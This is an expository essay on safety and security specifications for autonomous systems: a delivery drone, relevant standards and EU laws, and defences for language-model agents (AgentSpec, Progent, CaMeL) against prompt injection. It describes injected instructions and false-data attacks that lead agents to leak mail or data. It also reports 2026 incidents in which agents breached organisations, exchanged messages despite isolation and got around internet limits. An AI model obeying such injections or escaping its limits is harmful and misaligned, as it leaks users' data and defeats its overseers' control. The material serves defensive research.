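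The estimator's output cannot reveal that an assumption about the attacker is false, because it shows one suspect sensor whether or not the assumption holds. The evidence has to come from stored logs, an accident investigation or a researcher who demonstrates the attack. An assurance case should therefore list, next to each assumption about the attacker, what observation would refute it, who looks for that observation, and what the operator must stop doing if it is found.

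The drone's ladder of contracts makes this easier. If somebody shows that printed terrain fools the camera, the corridor claim no longer holds and only the limit on descent speed still applies. The company can immediately see that this limit alone is not enough to justify flying over a crowded street.

### What standards and laws require

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, find that most existing standards are based on a sequence of requirements, design and testing before deployment. The researchers call for standards that allow certification to continue while a system runs.

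Several instruments bear on degraded operation under attack. For road vehicles, the binding one is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Its voluntary companion is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes a close match between the requirements of the two. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) is guidance from the US standards institute NIST, published as Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2. UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for driverless vehicles, and ASTM F3269 is a voluntary practice for aircraft software. The EU has two relevant laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

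| Instrument | Whom it binds | Duty | Named degraded modes? | Numerical bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-160, Vol. 2 | Nobody outside the US government; guidance for federal agencies | Keep essential functions going, limit damage, recover | Covers secure transitions between normal and degraded modes | Each organisation defines its own measures |
| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers seeking approval for a vehicle type | Manage cyber risks from development until the last vehicle retires | Not among the grounds for refusal that it singles out | Approval authorities choose minimum levels |
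| ISO/SAE 21434 | Manufacturers and suppliers that adopt it | Manage risks and argue that those remaining are not unreasonable | Prescribes no specific solution | Depends on the risk assessment |
| UL 4600 | Developers that adopt it | Write a safety case and keep it valid | Yes, as part of the safety case | Developers set thresholds for their indicators |
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft developers that adopt it | Surround complex software with a monitor and a fallback | Yes, as recovery functions | Developers set the switching limits |
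| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Optional backup or fail-safe plans | Declared accuracy, but no bound under attack |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machinery sold in the EU | Control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | A safe state for autonomous mobile machines | Manufacturers set the limits of safety functions |

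#### Instruments that ask for a fallback

ASTM F3269 is the standard closest to the specifications described so far. It covers Simplex-style designs in which "recovery functions" serve as the backup controller. A developer who follows it must define the limits at which the monitor switches to these functions. The standard mainly addresses unreliable rather than hostile software, so the developer would need to argue separately that the monitor is isolated.

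UL 4600, which Chance and colleagues describe as a guide to developing safety cases for fully automated vehicles, ties measurable indicators to claims in the safety case. These indicators help detect assumptions that fail in service. For the drone, an indicator could be its distance from the route, with an alert at 17 m. If the drone reaches 18 m in service, some claim or assumption behind the 17 m bound is wrong, even though the drone is still inside its corridor.

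Ross and colleagues assume that an attacker will get through the defences and stay for a long time. Their goal of withstanding an attack applies even if nobody has detected it, which fits the drone's 9 m limit before the alarm. In a footnote, they define a "securely resilient" system as one that stays secure through a disruption, including the transitions between normal and degraded modes. This is a good description of what a transition table should achieve.

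The guidance does not set numerical limits. One definition of resilience it quotes requires recovery to an "acceptable" level of performance that lasts for an "acceptable" time. The STL formula's recovery deadline α and required duration β would supply the two time limits, and its requirement φ would specify the level. Ross and colleagues warn that an attacker may exploit confusion during recovery to gain a new foothold, and that organisations must decide how far to trust restored functions. The drone's designers dealt with this by requiring a technician's release.

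#### A process for road vehicles

UN Regulation 155 relies partly on an annex of known threats, which cannot be complete. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered the risks from all the threats listed. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant threats and make an "exhaustive" risk assessment, although there is no known point at which that task is finished.

The authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a real vehicle. The regulation highlights four grounds for refusal: an inadequate risk assessment, missing protection against identified risks, poor security for aftermarket software, and too little testing. An authority that objected to an undefined degraded mode would presumably have to base the objection on one of these.

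Authorities must tell each other what minimum performance levels they apply, so that others can comment. A manufacturer could therefore have to meet a numerical minimum, but it would come from the authority's practice.

The duties after sale are more useful for an assurance case because they produce records that could reveal a false assumption about an attacker. UNECE requires manufacturers to monitor registered vehicles, keep the risk assessment current and provide data for analysing attacks. The certificate for the manufacturer's security processes also expires after at most three years, which forces a reassessment.

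ISO/SAE use the term "cybersecurity case" for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that risks are not unreasonable. Under their standard, a missing requirement is a weakness, so an engineer can record an undefined degraded mode as a problem before anybody finds an attack that exploits it. But the standard is applied to one vehicle function at a time, such as braking. An attack that uses one function to disable the fallback of another could go unnoticed unless somebody reads the cases for both functions together.

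#### Two EU laws

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults and to attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but a figure for normal operation does not limit what happens under attack. The article gives backup plans as an example of how to achieve robustness but does not require them in every case.

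The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For cars and drones, the Act mostly works indirectly, by requiring the EU to take the Act's standards into account when it writes rules for those sectors.

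The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the warehouse robot but not the delivery drone, because it excludes aircraft. It addresses only "reasonably foreseeable" attempts, so the difficulty of listing attacks returns, since manufacturers and regulators may disagree about what was foreseeable. A more specific provision bars both the machine and its operator from changing the settings of safety functions if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that weakened its own requirements to finish a task would still have to leave those settings unchanged.

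### Safety and security, together or apart

Rules for vehicle cybersecurity and safe driving are in separate documents, and different teams often analyse the two. Safety analysts commonly study one failure at a time. Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023) argue in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* that this approach is very hard to justify for attacks.

One study modelled a driverless car with a perception system and a separate safety monitor, and calculated the probability of an accident within 100 hours of driving. Without an attack, the probability was 0.42%. It rose to 14% when an attack made the monitor ten times more likely to fail on hazards that the car had correctly detected. Each of the other four kinds of damage had almost no effect alone, but all five together raised the probability above 90%.

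The baseline accident risk looks too low. The paper's listed rates imply about 16,000 road hazards in 100 hours, each with a slightly more than one in a million chance of causing an accident, which gives a risk of nearly 2% without any attack. The published baseline also hardly grows over the next thousand hours, although the car keeps meeting hazards. The researchers probably set the attack multipliers to zero in the baseline, so that a successful attack removed accidents instead of leaving their rate unchanged. If so, damaging the monitor increases the risk about sevenfold, not thirtyfold, and the other single attacks may be more harmful than they appear. Kosari and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not base the attack rates on data. The argument against assuming a single exploited weakness does not depend on these figures.

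Separate teams can miss this kind of interaction. A safety team may accept a mediocre perception system because it relies on the monitor, while a security team that doesn't know how much depends on the monitor protects it no better than the radio. Their measures can also conflict. Kosari and colleagues cite a review by Lisova and others, which found that safety and security solutions do not always support each other, for example because one adds delay elsewhere. The drone's security team might add a message check that delays the switch between modes, without knowing how little delay the safety team's bound allows.

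There are also good reasons to keep the safety and security analyses separate. A safety analysis can stay valid for years if the machine and its surroundings don't change, whereas a newly published software flaw can invalidate a security analysis overnight. If the two are combined, every such flaw might require the whole document to be reviewed again. Engineers can measure how often a motor fails, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often an attacker will succeed, so multiplying the two probabilities gives a result that looks more reliable than it is. The company may also want to show its safety argument to suppliers and the public without revealing every way to attack the system. Finally, a second team may question an assumption that the first has stopped noticing.

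Ross and colleagues treat safety and security as separate specialities, with systems engineers responsible for the trade-offs between them. For the drone, the safety and security teams could work separately but share the unacceptable outcomes from the STPA-Sec analysis and a single list of assumptions. If the safety team listed "at most one position source is wrong at a time", the security team would try to make both sources wrong at once.

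## Software agents built on language models

The delivery company also uses a software agent to handle customers' email. The agent is a large language model connected to tools, functions that search the mailbox, look up an order or send a message. The model reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next call, until it classifies the task as finished.

Designers of language-model agents lack much of what the drone's designers relied on. No law of motion limits what an agent can do in the next tenth of a second, so nobody can calculate the kind of recoverable region that Simplex requires. A single call, such as one that sends an email, can do all the damage before anyone can stop it. Agents are easier to control than drones in one respect, because software can hold back every call until a monitor has checked it. But the task arrives in ordinary language from someone unfamiliar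 with transition tables, so somebody has to write part of the specification anew for each request.

The hardest problem is that instructions and data both reach the model as text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a stranger who emails a user's assistant and tells it to forward all the user's messages to a third party. The model may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and any text the agent reads can carry it, including web pages and shared files.

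Developers train models to resist such messages, but training does not guarantee that a model will resist a message nobody has tried. Designers can instead treat the model as a component that may output anything, as the drone's designers treated the satellite receiver. The specification then states which tool calls and data flows are allowed, without describing the model's internal reasoning.

### An email assistant with a read-only mode

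Suppose a manager writes: "Summarise this morning's complaints about late parcels and send the summary to Dana at the depot." The policy for this task could be:

| Action | Nominal mode | Read-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read this morning's messages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look up an order | Allowed | Allowed |
| Show the manager a draft | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send an email | Only to Dana | Blocked |
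| Open a web link | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete messages or change settings | Blocked | Blocked |

Opening a link can send company data to whoever runs the site, because the address itself can contain that data. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), a study of defences for small models, therefore checks web addresses even in tools that only read.

The invariant concerns outgoing data and holds in both modes:

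□ (the assistant sends message m to r → r ∈ readers(m))

Here readers(m) is the set of people who may see every item that went into m. If staff and Ms Okafor may read her complaint, and staff and Mr Lee may read his, only staff may read a summary of both. The assistant can send the summary to Dana, a staff member, but not to either customer, whatever instructions for the model the complaints contain.

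Checking secrecy often requires comparing several traces, as described in the first section. Labelling data reduces this to a check on one trace, but labels can miss implicit flows. For example, if the assistant emails a supplier "please call" only when a customer reports an injury, the email reveals the injury even though it contains no customer data.

The assistant enters read-only mode when the model attempts a call that the nominal policy blocks. Only the manager can end this mode, on a screen that the assistant cannot write to. An attacker can still trigger the mode by sending an email, just as an attacker with a radio can force the drone to land. But restarting the assistant is much easier than relaunching a drone. The manager can set the suspicious message aside and start the task again with a fresh copy of the assistant that has not read it.

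### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules with a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. For the email assistant, a rule could read:

```
rule @inspect_outgoing
trigger send_email
check !recipient_is_staff
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. When a rule's trigger occurs and all its conditions are true, the software can stop the agent, ask the user, run an action that the designers chose, or have the model re-examine its plan. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead, so the software does not stop a harmful action that nobody wrote a rule for.

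Wang and colleagues tested their handwritten rules on 750 risky instructions, in 25 categories, for an agent that runs code. They report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs. In their table, 333 of 422 attempts to run code (79%) broke a rule. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. Most of the remaining misses involved side-channel weaknesses, where the rules caught 3 of 25 programs. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 that they judged harmless to run.

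With the rules in place, a simulated household robot carried out none of its hazardous instructions, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

The results are good, but the dangerous instructions came from the user, so the tests don't show how well the rules work against an attacker who hides instructions in an email.

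The researchers also had a language model write the rules. These rules caught 87.26% of the risky code, but some covered only the files named in the examples. One rule for the robot banned all pouring, so it could no longer water a plant. The paper describes 95.56% both as the precision of the robot's rules and as the share of risky cases they stopped. The second description is hard to reconcile with the reported recall of 70.96%, because recall normally means the share of risky cases caught.

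### Progent

Progent starts from the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule allows. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe how it creates and changes its policy:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. It has not yet seen any text from outside.
2. Ordinary code checks each call against the rules. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. After a blocked call, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.
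3. After a call, the model may propose a new policy based on what the agent has learned.
4. A solver checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise Progent applies it automatically.

Progent accepts a new policy without approval only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. Permissions can therefore shrink without approval, but somebody must approve any expansion, an arrangement that resembles the drone's latch.

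In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. The tasks are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Nobody could have written the full policy before the agent read the list, so Progent requests an expansion. A later email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Forwarding it would require a second expansion, which the user can refuse.

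The solver checks only whether one set of permissions contains the other. In the same example, the expanded policy first allows Slack messages to anyone, and an update then limits them to the user's own account. If a forged result had supplied the attacker's account name instead, limiting messages to that account would also have counted as a narrowing.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent's task success rate stayed close to its rate without Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

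In these main tests, the software automatically approved every expansion of permissions. The researchers chose this to represent a careless user. The guarantee about shrinking permissions therefore did not affect the main results, which measure the quality of the model's rules.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. For the manager's request, it works like this:

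1. A "privileged" model sees the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program: find this morning's complaints, summarise them, send the summary to Dana.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model never sees the complaints.
3. To summarise them, the program calls a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
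5. Before each call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

A complaint containing the instruction "forward this mailbox" can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program. The labels address a subtler attack, which feeds false data into the steps already planned. For example, if the program takes a recipient's address from an email, an attacker can supply a false one. A policy can then use the address's label to refuse to send private data there.

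Progent can carry out the request "do what the email from my colleague says", but CaMeL cannot, because its privileged model must fix the plan without reading the email that contains the steps.

#### Rules about the whole plan

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add rules written in temporal logic and check the agent's plan, which is a program, against them before it runs. One rule requires human approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network, and another requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. No monitor could detect a violation of the second rule in a running system, because the agent could still deal with the ticket later. The checker can detect one in the plan because the plan is a finite program. If a plan fails, the checker returns an example of the violation and the model tries to repair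 the plan.

In a small test with seven deliberately faulty plans, the added layer caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this difference is expected.

### What independent tests found

Xu and colleagues ran Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 freely available models, most of them small enough to run on a company's own computers. Each model also wrote its own policies or programs. The table gives averages:

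| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and they largely determine what a task costs.

When a model wrote a poor policy for Progent, one of the two older designs, attacks got through, which Xu and colleagues call failing open. CaMeL, the other, failed closed, meaning that a program the model wrote poorly didn't run. This happened in up to 68% of cases for one model. Larger models in the same family did not help Progent. Attack success rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more readily.

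In CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed, fixed code derives the policy from the tool descriptions, and the agent may write to a recipient or pay an amount only if the user's request states that recipient or amount. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed fewer than a third of its tasks. CapLite also does not restrict the text of the agent's messages.

Assessments of CaMeL's usefulness differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports "comparable task performance" to an unprotected agent. *AgentSys* (2026) found that with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed 29.97% of harmless tasks, against 63.54% without a defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while Progent completed 59. Both re-runs come from papers that present competing designs, which is a reason for some caution,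 but their completion rates for CaMeL agree closely, at about 30%.

CaMeL's performance seems to depend heavily on the planning model. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on a set of industrial tasks, but only 13.4 for the two strongest. CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because the planner must write code for results it will never see.

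For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL raised the models' output on 17 tasks from about 13,000 to 456,000 tokens. The defended agent had five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

#### False data instead of instructions

Newer models resist the standard attacks much better. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence. The fall from 39.9% to 1.0% with Progent is therefore weak evidence of how much Progent would protect a current model against the same attacks.

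The same study also injected false data instead of instructions. Between 22.2% and 50.0% of these attacks succeeded against every defence except CaMeL's strictest setting. None succeeded against that setting, which also tracks implicit flows. For the email assistant, such an attack might be a forged order record that leads to a refund to the wrong person. Training a model to ignore commands doesn't help, because the message contains no command.

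#### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent delegates work to another, even if CaMeL protects both. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent fetched job applications from a database and asked a second agent to send a summary. The coordinator included the summary in its written request. The second agent treated the whole request as trusted, including an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

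This is the composition problem from the section on contracts. The second agent assumes that its request is trustworthy, but the first agent doesn't guarantee this. The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels.

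No attack succeeded against one of the models, GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large trial.

### Degraded modes for agents

Several 2026 designs include something like the assistant's read-only mode. Sharma and Shah (2026) propose in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that an agent whose results look doubtful should retry, switch to another provider, hand over to a human or stop, but they report no experiments. CapLite prompts the user to confirm any recipient that the request didn't name, but nobody answered these prompts in the tests, so each such task counted as a failure.

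Progent's approval settings come closest to a measurement. With the first policy frozen for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded. Refusing all expansions gave the best security of the automatic settings. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Expansions made up 6% of policy updates, so the reviewer had fairly little to review.

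However, each setting stayed fixed throughout a task. None of these experiments measured a switch into a restricted mode after a suspected attack, the harm done before the switch, or the return to normal operation. They also did not measure how reviewers perform when they are tired from handling many approval requests in a day.

The trigger for switching an assistant to read-only mode would need testing first. In Xu and colleagues' runs, Progent's policies blocked between 25% and 77% of the agent's attempts to send or change something while under attack, and they also kept it from completing many harmless tasks. An assistant that switched at its first blocked call would probably be read-only much of the time.

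An agent can also cause harm by stopping. If it halts after cancelling one booking but before making the next, the customer has neither. Nikolaou and colleagues include a case in which an agent never isolates a compromised computer. An attacker who wants that outcome may only need to put a security agent into read-only mode.

### When the walls were not there

The designs above assume that an outsider misleads an agent whose user and surroundings are sound. In the most serious incidents of 2026, agents exceeded their assigned scope during the developers' own work.

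OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents, which were taking part in a security evaluation, had probably attacked the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

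In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar failure, in which its Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, OpenAI paused a training run after an agent got around a limit on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

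The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's model attacked targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The whole environment was simulated, and the testers had switched off the model's security filters.

These cases matter for the specifications because a guarantee that assumes isolation no longer applies once isolation fails. Shi and colleagues check tool calls, reasoning that all of an agent's outside effects pass through them. That holds for an email assistant with six tools. But an agent that can run any program has a single tool with nearly unlimited effects, so the barrier around that program belongs in the trusted base, and engineers have to attack it themselves before relying on it.

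CaMeL's separation of plan and data offers little protection if the privileged model itself exceeds its task, because the unauthorised step is already in the plan. Only the policies on individual calls can still block that step, and only if someone other than the model wrote them.

### Can a list of permitted actions be complete enough?

He and Yu (2026) argue in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that fixed rules miss the mistakes that matter most. In their example, an agent has to free disk space on a backup volume. It misunderstands the name of a folder called "active" and deletes the database's only usable restore points, using a well-formed command that it has permission to run.

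He and Yu propose that several other models, with different makers and roles, examine each change and vote before it takes effect. In a test based on 500 invented changes to computer systems, a single checking model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the voting panel approved 0.3%. The vote added 1.5 to 4 seconds. The results leave out ambiguous cases, where judgement should be most valuable. He and Yu acknowledge that the checkers can share blind spots and that an attacker can plant instructions in the material the checkers read.

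*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) raises a related objection. It applied AgentSpec to agents that had drifted from their role or rewritten their goal, using three rules that covered deleting files, sending data out and opening system files. Because those rules were aimed at different failures, this is weak evidence about what a larger set could catch. Still, it is hard to imagine how a rule about tool names and arguments could recognise a rewritten goal.

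Writing good rules is also difficult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and describes writing them by hand as error-prone. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that small models do no better, since the policies these models wrote both let attacks through and blocked legitimate work.

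The argument for action policies is that they only need to rule out unacceptable losses, not describe good behaviour. A company that started by listing those losses, as in STPA-Sec, would soon include the destruction of all backups. The corresponding rule, that no agent may delete the last restore point, would have stopped He and Yu's agent regardless of how it misread the folder's name.

This works best when the agent has a narrow job. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that recommends deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks, as a fair trade of usefulness for security. The email assistant's policy fits in six rows because the assistant does only a few things. If an agent is supposed to do whatever an employee could, I doubt anyone can write a policy for it that is both short enough to review and permissive enough for the agent to be useful.

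### Behaviour documents written in prose

AI developers also publish long documents in ordinary language about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Whether these count as specifications depends on their intended use.

A specification, in the sense used for the drone, must determine whether a given trace is acceptable. The rule "Send customer data only to staff" does this once someone has listed the staff. Under the rule "Share no more than the recipient needs", two careful readers could disagree about the same email. Such imprecise rules can still be useful, as the Highway Code contains them and guides millions of drivers.

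Rules written in prose can cover cases that nobody listed. A rule to take care with irreversible actions applies to the backup folder, to a bank transfer and to tools that don't exist yet. Developers can use such rules to train models and to judge their answers, and the low success rate of injected instructions against recent models shows that training can change behaviour a great deal. But training changes only how often a model misbehaves, so it can't guarantee S ⊆ P, which requires that no trace be bad.

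Enforcement is the harder problem. Only a person or another model can check a trace against a prose rule, and the trace includes whatever the attacker wrote. A model that reads a malicious email to judge it is exposed to the same instructions as the agent.

Some requirements written in prose can be translated into logical formulas. Nikolaou and colleagues use a model to extract requirements from a user's request, and restrict its output to a fixed set of forms, such as "b is allowed only after a". Ordinary code then rejects any statement that names an unknown tool and translates the rest into temporal logic. As with FRET, a person can read the intermediate version and object to it. The email assistant's rule about recipients can be translated this way, but the instruction to write to customers politely has to remain guidance for the model.
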